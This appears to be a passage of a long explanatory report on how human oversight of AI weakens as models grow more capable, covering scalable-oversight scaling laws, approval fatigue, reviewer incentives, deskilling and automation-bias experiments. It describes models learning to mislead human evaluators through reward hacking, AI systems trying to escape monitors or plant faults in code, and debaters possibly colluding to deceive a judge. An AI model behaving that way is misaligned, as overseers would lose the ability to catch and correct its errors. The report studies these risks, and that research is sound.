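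Suppose a company gives a model ten safety tests, and a dangerous model would pass any one of them 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten about six times in a million. If they all rely on the same assumption, for instance that the model can't recognise a test, it might pass all ten 30% of the time. An overseer who found each test well designed still couldn't tell which figure was right without knowing how the tests might fail together, and that takes a good understanding of the whole programme.

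People have always supervised others who know more than they do, and a weaker judge can manage this when other protections are in place. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique and most directors can't audit their own accountants, yet both arrangements work tolerably well. Patients also rely on the surgeon's licence and reputation, and on the threat of a lawsuit. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the social norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to delegate to people do not constrain AI systems, which can also fail in unintuitive ways. Most of the protections needed for AI do not exist yet.

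### Whether AI is ahead where checking is hard

AI's lead is clearest in subjects where work is easy to check, and that ease may be part of the reason. A developer can reward a model whenever its proof passes the Lean checker, so the skill of human raters doesn't limit what the model can learn.

The pattern weakens the argument as a description of the present, because people could still judge the office and research work that Epoch AI graded by hand.

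This may not last, given how quickly AI agents have improved on freelance projects, and the change would be hard to notice. Epoch's graders could see the flaws in the models' research because they knew more than the models did. If a later model overtook them, they might give the same mark to an excellent plan and a flawed one because they couldn't understand the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked researchers how to train a model on ratings from people who know less than it does. AISI's version of the problem assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover, even if the raters can't see it at the time.

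### What training on approval selects for

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two assumptions behind reinforcement learning from human feedback: that raters recognise good performance, and that the reward model faithfully reproduces their preferences. The argument from the capability gap is an objection to the first assumption.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to hard questions are right, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 70% are visibly wrong. A rater approves everything except the visibly wrong answers. She is a useful judge at this stage, because she rejects seven out of eight wrong answers, and an answer she approves has a 67% chance of being right, up from 20%.

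The developers now train the model until the visibly wrong answers disappear, while right answers remain twice as common as convincing wrong ones. The model has improved a great deal, since 67% of its answers are now right. The rater is just as skilled as before, but she now approves every answer. Her hit rate has therefore fallen from 88% to zero, and her approval no longer changes anyone's estimate of whether an answer is right.

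Real training won't necessarily preserve that ratio. If convincing wrong answers are easier for the model to produce than right ones, their share may grow. If the developers can reward correctness directly, by running a program or checking a proof, convincing wrong answers will get no reward.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) seems to provide direct evidence of this effect. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's programs and answers to questions about reading passages were correct, then compared their verdicts with the known answers. After training on a reward that stood in for human approval, the models became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators approved wrong outputs more often, by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Their overall error rate on programming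 rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, where random guessing would have given 50%. On the reading questions, they also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence.

These figures are now weak evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiments' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

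In a longer post under the same title, the critics write that they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. One corrected experiment also can't show that the effect is absent elsewhere. But the case for the claim now rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and we can't use the 2024 figures to estimate how large the effect is in practice.

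### A formula for the overseer's chances

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and borrowed the Elo ratings that chess federations use to rank players. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and the other system has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

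p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins 50% of the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins 1%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

These ratings measure skill in one role in one game, so equal ratings don't imply equal intelligence. In a game that favours inspectors, a fairly dim inspector can have even odds against a clever cheat. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a second rule to connect a model's general ability, g, with its rating in a particular role. They proposed a line with a plateau at each end:

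- below a threshold g₁, the rating stays at a low level E₁;
- between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, it rises steadily and equals E₁ + α(g − g₁);
- above g₂, it stays at a high level E₂.

The slope α is the number of rating points gained for each point of general ability.

They first tried the rule on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models all played about equally badly. Above a certain level of ability, more capable models played better, until they had found the winning method and further ability made no difference.

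The two plateaus limit how much improving overseers can help. A judge on the lower plateau could become noticeably more intelligent and judge no better, because the work would still be beyond her, while a judge on the upper one has nothing left to gain. Between the plateaus, the benefit depends on how steeply her rating rises compared with that of the system she oversees.

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them. In the debate game, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In the code game, an overseer tries to spot a fault that another model has planted in a program. In Wargames, an AI monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, and a third model decides whether it escaped.

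Greater ability didn't always favour the system under oversight. In Mafia, the villagers' ratings rose more steeply with general ability than their opponent's did. In Wargames, the monitors improved while the systems they guarded stayed about the same. Debate judges also improved on most sets of questions, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed, as expected when each debater faces an opponent.

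The code game showed the opposite pattern. As models' general ability rose, they improved much faster at planting faults than at finding them. This was because more capable models planted more faults that worked, not because their working faults were more likely to escape detection. Engels and colleagues note that many of these faults would be obvious to people and that real attacks can span several files.

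### Overseers in a chain

A person may be too weak to oversee a very capable system directly but able to oversee one slightly more capable than herself. If that system proves trustworthy, it can oversee a stronger one, and so on up to the system that people want to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances at each step.

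Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail. Which effect wins depends on whether the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. Let A be that advantage in rating points, D the whole gap in general ability and n the number of steps. If both sides' ratings rise by one point for every point of general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

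[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

For a general gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 0.03% |

A chain of oversight steps helps only when the form of oversight already favours the overseer. When the overseer has a 400-point advantage, four steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%, and adding more steps then lowers it. Without an advantage, a single step across the whole gap works best, but its chance of success is only 1%.

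Engels and colleagues applied their method to the four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

Debate comes out well ahead mostly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% is less than two points better than a coin toss. Debate does have an advantage, since more capable judges do better while more capable debaters gain little, but hardly any of that benefit remains at this gap. The setup also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

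A much higher success rate could still be too low if people had to rely on it repeatedly. Suppose a company oversees each new generation of AI in this way, and a single failure means permanent loss of control. With a 90% chance of success each time, the company's chance of still being in control falls below half by the seventh generation.

The four percentages are extrapolations. The models in the experiments ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on the general scale, a spread of 274, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps, then multiplied the results to estimate how a chain would perform. This assumes that each step fails independently, but an early mistake could make later ones more likely.

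The scale is a questionable measure of intelligence. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two answers they prefer, so it partly measures the same human approval whose reliability is in doubt. The models were all available by April 2025 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. They were prompted to try to get past their overseers, whereas an agent that writes faulty refund code may do so by mistake. The overseers were also all language models, which don't get bored, while people tend to become less vigilant when a machine is usually right.

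## Why people check less as AI becomes more reliable

A reviewer who is able to find a fault may still miss it because she doesn't look. Suppose the refund engineer gets a better AI agent, whose changes contain a fault one time in a hundred instead of one in twenty. She can read code as well as before, but each check is less likely to find anything, so she has less reason to do it. After seeing many sound changes, she expects the next one to be sound too and reads it less closely. She also writes less code herself, so her skill eventually declines. Her oversight could therefore become nominal even if the agent never becomes more capable than she is.

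### What a check is worth

Suppose that checking a change takes ten minutes of effort worth $10, that a check finds 80% of faults, and that catching a fault saves the company $500. The expected benefit of a check is then

error rate × 0.8 × $500.

At a 5% error rate, the benefit of a check is $20, twice its $10 cost. At 1% the benefit is $4, so the company loses $6 on every check. The company breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. Even a reviewer who found every fault would only raise the benefit at a 1% error rate from $4 to $5.

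Checking can still be worthwhile for the company when errors are rare but very costly. If one change in 1,000 would leak customers' card details and cost $1 million, a $10 check that catches 80% of such faults is worth $800, and checking remains worthwhile until they are rarer than one in 80,000. But if a missed leak would cost the engineer only $2,000 in bonuses, a check is worth $1.60 to her and still takes $10 of effort, so she is better off approving changes unread even though the company wants her to check every one.

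A company can't easily pay a reviewer for checking because it can't see how hard she looked. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which keeping people vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI errs with probability p, a reviewer who makes an effort corrects an error with probability q, and the company pays according to whether the final output is right. If the reviewer makes an effort, the output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q).

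Suppose the company pays the engineer a bonus for every change that turns out to be right. Checking raises her chance of earning it by 0.8 × p, so the bonus has to be at least $10 / (0.8 × p) to make checking worth her effort. That is $250 at a 5% error rate, $1,250 at 1% and $12,500 at 0.1%. Most changes are right whether or not she checks, so the company pays the bonus on almost every one. At a 1% error rate, it would spend about $1,250 per change to get $10 worth of effort.

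Paying only for a random sample of changes doesn't help, since the bonus on each sampled change has to be correspondingly larger. Yin and colleagues show that the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p if pay rises linearly with accuracy. More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a perfect month, might cost less, but their cost also grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result assumes that the company can't fine its reviewers. Fines would be cheaper, but few people would take a job in which one missed fault cost them $12,500.

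According to Wharton, a company in this position might rationally delay adopting the AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Susan Athey and colleagues built an earlier model around a similar concern. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* explains that giving an AI system too much authority can reduce the effort people make.

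Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch planted errors. Suppose the company puts a known error into 5% of the changes and pays the engineer $250 for each one she catches. Her bonus averages $10 per change, enough to cover her effort, and it stays at $10 even if the AI's own errors disappear. She has to check everything because she can't tell which changes contain planted errors. The scheme fails if the planted errors look artificial, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors the AI really made.

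These models describe people who do only what benefits them, but many reviewers check carefully out of conscience or professional pride. The experiments by Yin and colleagues also simulate the reviewers' effort instead of observing it. Still, the models explain why a company can't count on careful checking just because it benefits the company.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Even a conscientious reviewer will catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. Most outputs that look suspicious are then sound, so in the signal detection model it makes sense for her to raise her threshold for rejecting them.

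Suppose there are N sound outputs for every faulty one, and that missing a fault is as bad as k needless rejections. The threshold that does the least harm overall is then

d′/2 + ln(N/k) / d′

standard deviations above the average sound output. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, and with k set at 20, this gives:

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Faults she catches | Sound outputs she rejects |
|---|---|---|
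| 1 in 10 | 92% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.2% |

She is equally good at telling faulty work from sound work in every row. A more able reviewer's hit rate falls less. For the careful reviewer in the earlier example, who had a d′ of about 3.5, it would fall from 98% to 74%.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is best known from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People who seldom find anything also tend to stop searching sooner. The higher threshold is sensible if a missed fault really is only 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, but it is dangerous if the reviewer has learned how harmful faults are from ordinary ones and a rare one is disastrous.

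### Too many requests

AI agents make this worse by producing a lot to review and often asking for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent is usually trying to get her own work done while she is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe, remember the agent's plan and foresee what could go wrong. Meanwhile, the agent produces reasoning, tool calls and results faster than she can read them. Most of its requests are harmless, so she gets used to approving them and stops paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

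*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the load grows with the number of agents, and that reviewers may stop scrutinising requests long before a failure reveals that they have.

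*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a day and one of them is malicious. One software filter sends all 300 to a reviewer, who is so tired by the end that she has a 20% chance of stopping the malicious one. Another filter sends her only the five most suspicious actions. It includes the malicious action 70% of the time, and she is alert enough to stop 90% of the malicious actions she sees. The second arrangement stops the malicious action 63% of the time, and it remains safer as long as the filter has more than about a 22% chance of including that action.

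Approvals from tired reviewers may also affect how the next system behaves. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired reviewers approve output that is confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals favours such output, and careful review becomes even less likely. The loop does not depend on the capability gap, because a rested reviewer could have found the faults. The paper presents the loop as a risk but does not measure it. Its claims about fatigue among people who oversee agents rely partly on developers' own accounts.

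Mitchell and colleagues question some people's expectation that users will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to approve a step in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can learn an agent's weaknesses as quickly as agents are changing.

### What people do when the AI sounds sure

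*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured how much less effort people make when an AI is confident. In an online experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. They saw each statement alongside an estimate of the probability that it was true, made by GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in July 2024. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to be accurate on average, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accuracy also improved their chances of winning $20.

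In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it put the chance at 50%. In a second stage, other participants judged some statements with the AI's estimates and some without. Seeing the estimates made them 9% less likely to consult outside sources and 11% less likely to click on the search link beside the statement. Agarwal and colleagues contrast these modest drops with an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%.

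Participants' reduced effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only what they had found out themselves. Showing them the AI's estimates lowered that rate by 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated as probably false, and hardly at all for the rest.

Participants relied on the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have scored higher by copying its answer, but they didn't, mainly because they overrated their own information. They made less effort and still overruled the AI too often, which complicates the idea that people drift into trusting the machine. However, they were amateurs working for small, equal stakes, and they saw the correct answer after every statement, which reviewers of agents rarely do. Experiments that plant wrong advice test more directly whether people defer to AI when they shouldn't.

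### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can take away the skills people need when it fails. An operator who used to run a chemical plant by hand now watches the controls and takes over in an emergency. To do that well, she needs practised skill and an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing, both of which she used to get from running it. Because she now rarely takes over, she is out of practice when she has to deal with a situation the automation couldn't handle.

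After a year of approving code she didn't write, the refund engineer may also forget why the payment system treats repeated requests as it does, which would make the double refund harder for her to spot. The capability gap between her and the AI would then have widened even though the AI hadn't improved.

Concern about lost skill far exceeds the evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but those people may just have thought less while writing, without losing the ability to write. In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study.

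In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

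The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though these were too rare for a firm comparison.

A comparison of two periods can't show that the AI caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the periods in ways that adjustment may not fully capture, and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Inspection time matters because the doctors seem to have become much busier. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even though the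 researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the tool's introduction. Doctors who hurried would have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had lost any skill. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

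| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI's help. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they found that using the AI had not significantly changed either group's ability to find polyps without it.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once the AI is gone. If so, the loss is more like a habit of waiting for the AI's marks than a lost ability, and an overseer who never stops using AI would not recover. The Norwegian trial also excluded the smallest polyps, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or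 fewer examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Other evidence on learning is mildly encouraging. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their hospital introduced AI, and those who were already good at it improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors. Over such long periods, the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of ordinary experience.

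Colonoscopy also makes it relatively easy for doctors who use AI to keep their skills, because they still steer the camera and look at every stretch of bowel. An engineer who approves an AI agent's code, by contrast, may do none of the work she is judging.

### When checking less makes sense

A reviewer may be right to check less because the AI has become better than she is. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's estimates and 72.3% with them. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided every statement it was confident about and people decided the rest. Hiding the AI's estimates from those people made almost no difference to accuracy.

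People have less to add when models are better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best arrangement would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would improve overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model as they did to GPT-4o.

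Every mistake in that experiment counted equally, so it made sense to maximise average accuracy. But an AI system that is right more often than its reviewer could still occasionally make an error that she would have recognised and that does more harm than all its other errors combined.

Checking becomes worth its cost again when people know where the AI tends to fail. Wharton recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the agent's 1% error rate comes mostly from changes to the payment code, which make up a tenth of all changes and are faulty 8% of the time. Checking one of these changes is worth $32 and costs $10. If the engineer checks only them, she catches 64% of all faults with a tenth of the effort of checking every change. This works only for known weaknesses, so it fails if a more capable agent makes its remaining errors in unexpected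 places.

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if people can no longer cope when the AI is absent or wrong. They propose that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI switched off and measure doctors' performance with and without it. The World Economic Forum article makes the same case for office workers, citing pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot.

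It is unclear how much practice this would take. The Polish doctors performed 47% of their examinations without AI during the second period, which is far more unaided work than most such schemes would provide. If AI caused the fall in detection, working unaided about half the time was not enough to prevent it. Practice also takes time away from oversight. If the engineer writes code without AI one day a week, she has a fifth less time to review changes.

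## What experiments on automation bias have found

A reviewer who relies too heavily on an automated system can make a commission error, which is acting on the system's wrong advice, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the payments company gives its engineer an AI code checker, she makes a commission error when she rewrites a sound line that the checker wrongly flagged, and an omission error when she doesn't look for the double refund because the checker didn't flag it. She is less likely to discover the omission, since nothing on her screen gives her a reason to look again.

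Psychologists first studied both errors in aircraft cockpits. In experiments in the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The instruments were always right, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to announce an event, people who had it were more likely to miss the event than people who had only the instruments. Some also followed the computer's advice when the instruments contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that both experts and beginners were prone to these errors, and that neither training nor instructions prevented them.

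### Planting wrong advice

Most later experiments follow a similar plan. The researchers choose cases whose answers they know, show participants advice on each one, and make some of the advice wrong. Often they write the advice themselves and label it as an AI's. They then count how often participants follow the wrong advice.

People also make mistakes without AI advice, so a wrong answer alone isn't evidence of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment in breast imaging, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Even a match can be a coincidence, so it helps to know how well the same people do without advice.

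The measured effect of wrong AI advice depends heavily on what it is compared with. If people get 60% of cases right by themselves, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice, then wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 points compared with unaided work and by 40 points compared with correct advice. Only the first comparison measures the harm from wrong advice. The second also includes the benefit of correct advice, and it is the one that the best-known experiments report.

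### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports the size of each experience group and says the most experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice.

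| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The beginners did almost as well as the veterans when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. The veterans did better when the suggestions were wrong, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

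Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones and not with unaided reading, but a rough model can separate the two things that the figures combine. Let w be the share of cases in which a reader simply adopts the suggestion, and u the share she gets right when she judges for herself. Her accuracy is then

w + (1 − w)u when the suggestion is right, and (1 − w)u when it is wrong.

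The difference between the two is w. On this model, the inexperienced readers adopted the suggestion in 60% of cases and the very experienced ones in 37%. The implied unaided accuracy is 49% for the inexperienced group, 57% for the middle group and 72% for the very experienced group. Experience seems to have helped readers both to defer less and to be right more often when they didn't defer.

The model assumes that readers adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often, and that the cases with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. Neither assumption is certain, but the model shows why the fall to 19.8% doesn't mean that the AI left the inexperienced readers worse off. With 28 of the 40 suggestions correct, they would have got about 62% right overall, compared with the 49% that the model implies for their unaided work. The veterans would have got about 71% right, roughly what they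 could have managed alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* criticises the experiment as a guide to practice because nothing depended on the readings and because 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The high error rate could overstate the harm from wrong advice, because readers received more of it than they would in a hospital. It could also understate the harm, because frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, and radiologists who work with a more reliable system might follow a wrong suggestion even more readily. Average reading time fell during the experiment, according to RSNA. Readers may have come to rely more on the system, or they may have become used to the software.

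Two smaller experiments did include unaided reading, and one of them tested omission errors. Ten readers from the breast-screening service of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The researchers also tracked eye movements, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. This suggests that they searched less, rather than seeing the cancers and dismissing them.

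The other experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested commission errors. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group contained only a few people, so the last result is weak evidence that very experienced readers avoid the bias. Those in the mammogram experiment were clearly affected by it.

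Hospitals also need to know how often the AI is wrong in practice. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual group, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group. Radiologists may be quite susceptible to wrong advice and still find more cancers with a good system than without one. However, an average over 100,000 women reveals little about what they would do if the system failed.

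### Bad advice from a machine or from a colleague

Some people hope that those who understand AI will be harder to mislead. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

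Three physicians graded the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given unaltered advice and 73.3% for those given advice with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

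These averages understate the effect of faulty recommendations because only half of the cases contained an error. If the groups did equally well on the other cases, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on these cases fell by about 40 points.

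The trial shows that this training didn't make doctors immune. It can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. (Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge on 72 doctors with AI training.)

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised the more basic objection that wrong information from any source would have had the same effect. A doctor who consults a textbook with a misprint, or a colleague who has misread the scan, will also reason worse. Since every doctor in the trial was offered advice from the same AI, the result doesn't show whether doctors are especially susceptible to wrong advice from machines or would be misled as easily by any other source.

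A third group could settle the matter if its members received identical flawed recommendations attributed to a human specialist. Zwaan and her co-authors would be right if this group did as badly as the doctors who thought the advice came from ChatGPT. If it did better, the difference would measure automation bias in the strict sense. A fourth group, given no advice, would show how much harm the errors did under either name.

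In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays with advice to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who had less training in reading such images. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers randomly told participants that it came from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays. Radiologists' diagnoses were 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors' were 38% more accurate. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

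The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. A reviewer's stated scepticism about AI is therefore a poor guide to how closely she checks its work.

Gaube and colleagues also found wide variation between individuals. Of the radiologists, about 28% got both cases with wrong advice wrong, and another 28% got both right. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, each of these groups would be 25%. Two such cases per person are too few to show much about who is reliably good at spotting wrong advice.

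A newer and larger experiment did find an effect of the label, though only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each saw a student's work, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10 said to come from either a colleague or an algorithm. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then chose the grade they thought the work deserved.

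A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would miss the fair grade by 3 points. When the grade was too harsh, teachers missed by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the human label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the grade was too lenient, teachers missed by 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

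The label mattered less than the grade itself. Roughly half of the harsh error and three fifths of the lenient one remained after the teachers' review, whoever had supposedly given the grade, even though the list in front of them made the fair grade almost obvious. Teachers corrected harsh marks somewhat less when the marks were labelled as AI-generated. This effect appeared among teachers with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not clearly among the rest. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons between subgroups, but the results do not support the expectation that the best-educated reviewers will defer least.

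Zwaan and her co-authors therefore seem to be mostly right about the cause. People give too much weight to advice in general, and little or no extra weight to advice labelled as a machine's. The worry about oversight remains, because an engineer who approves an agent's faulty code has let the fault through whether or not she would have approved a colleague's. But the cause affects what might help. Warning people about the machine's mistakes could help if they deferred out of awe for machines, but if any suggestion sways them once they have seen it, it might be better to have them make up their own minds first.

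### An AI that gradually failed

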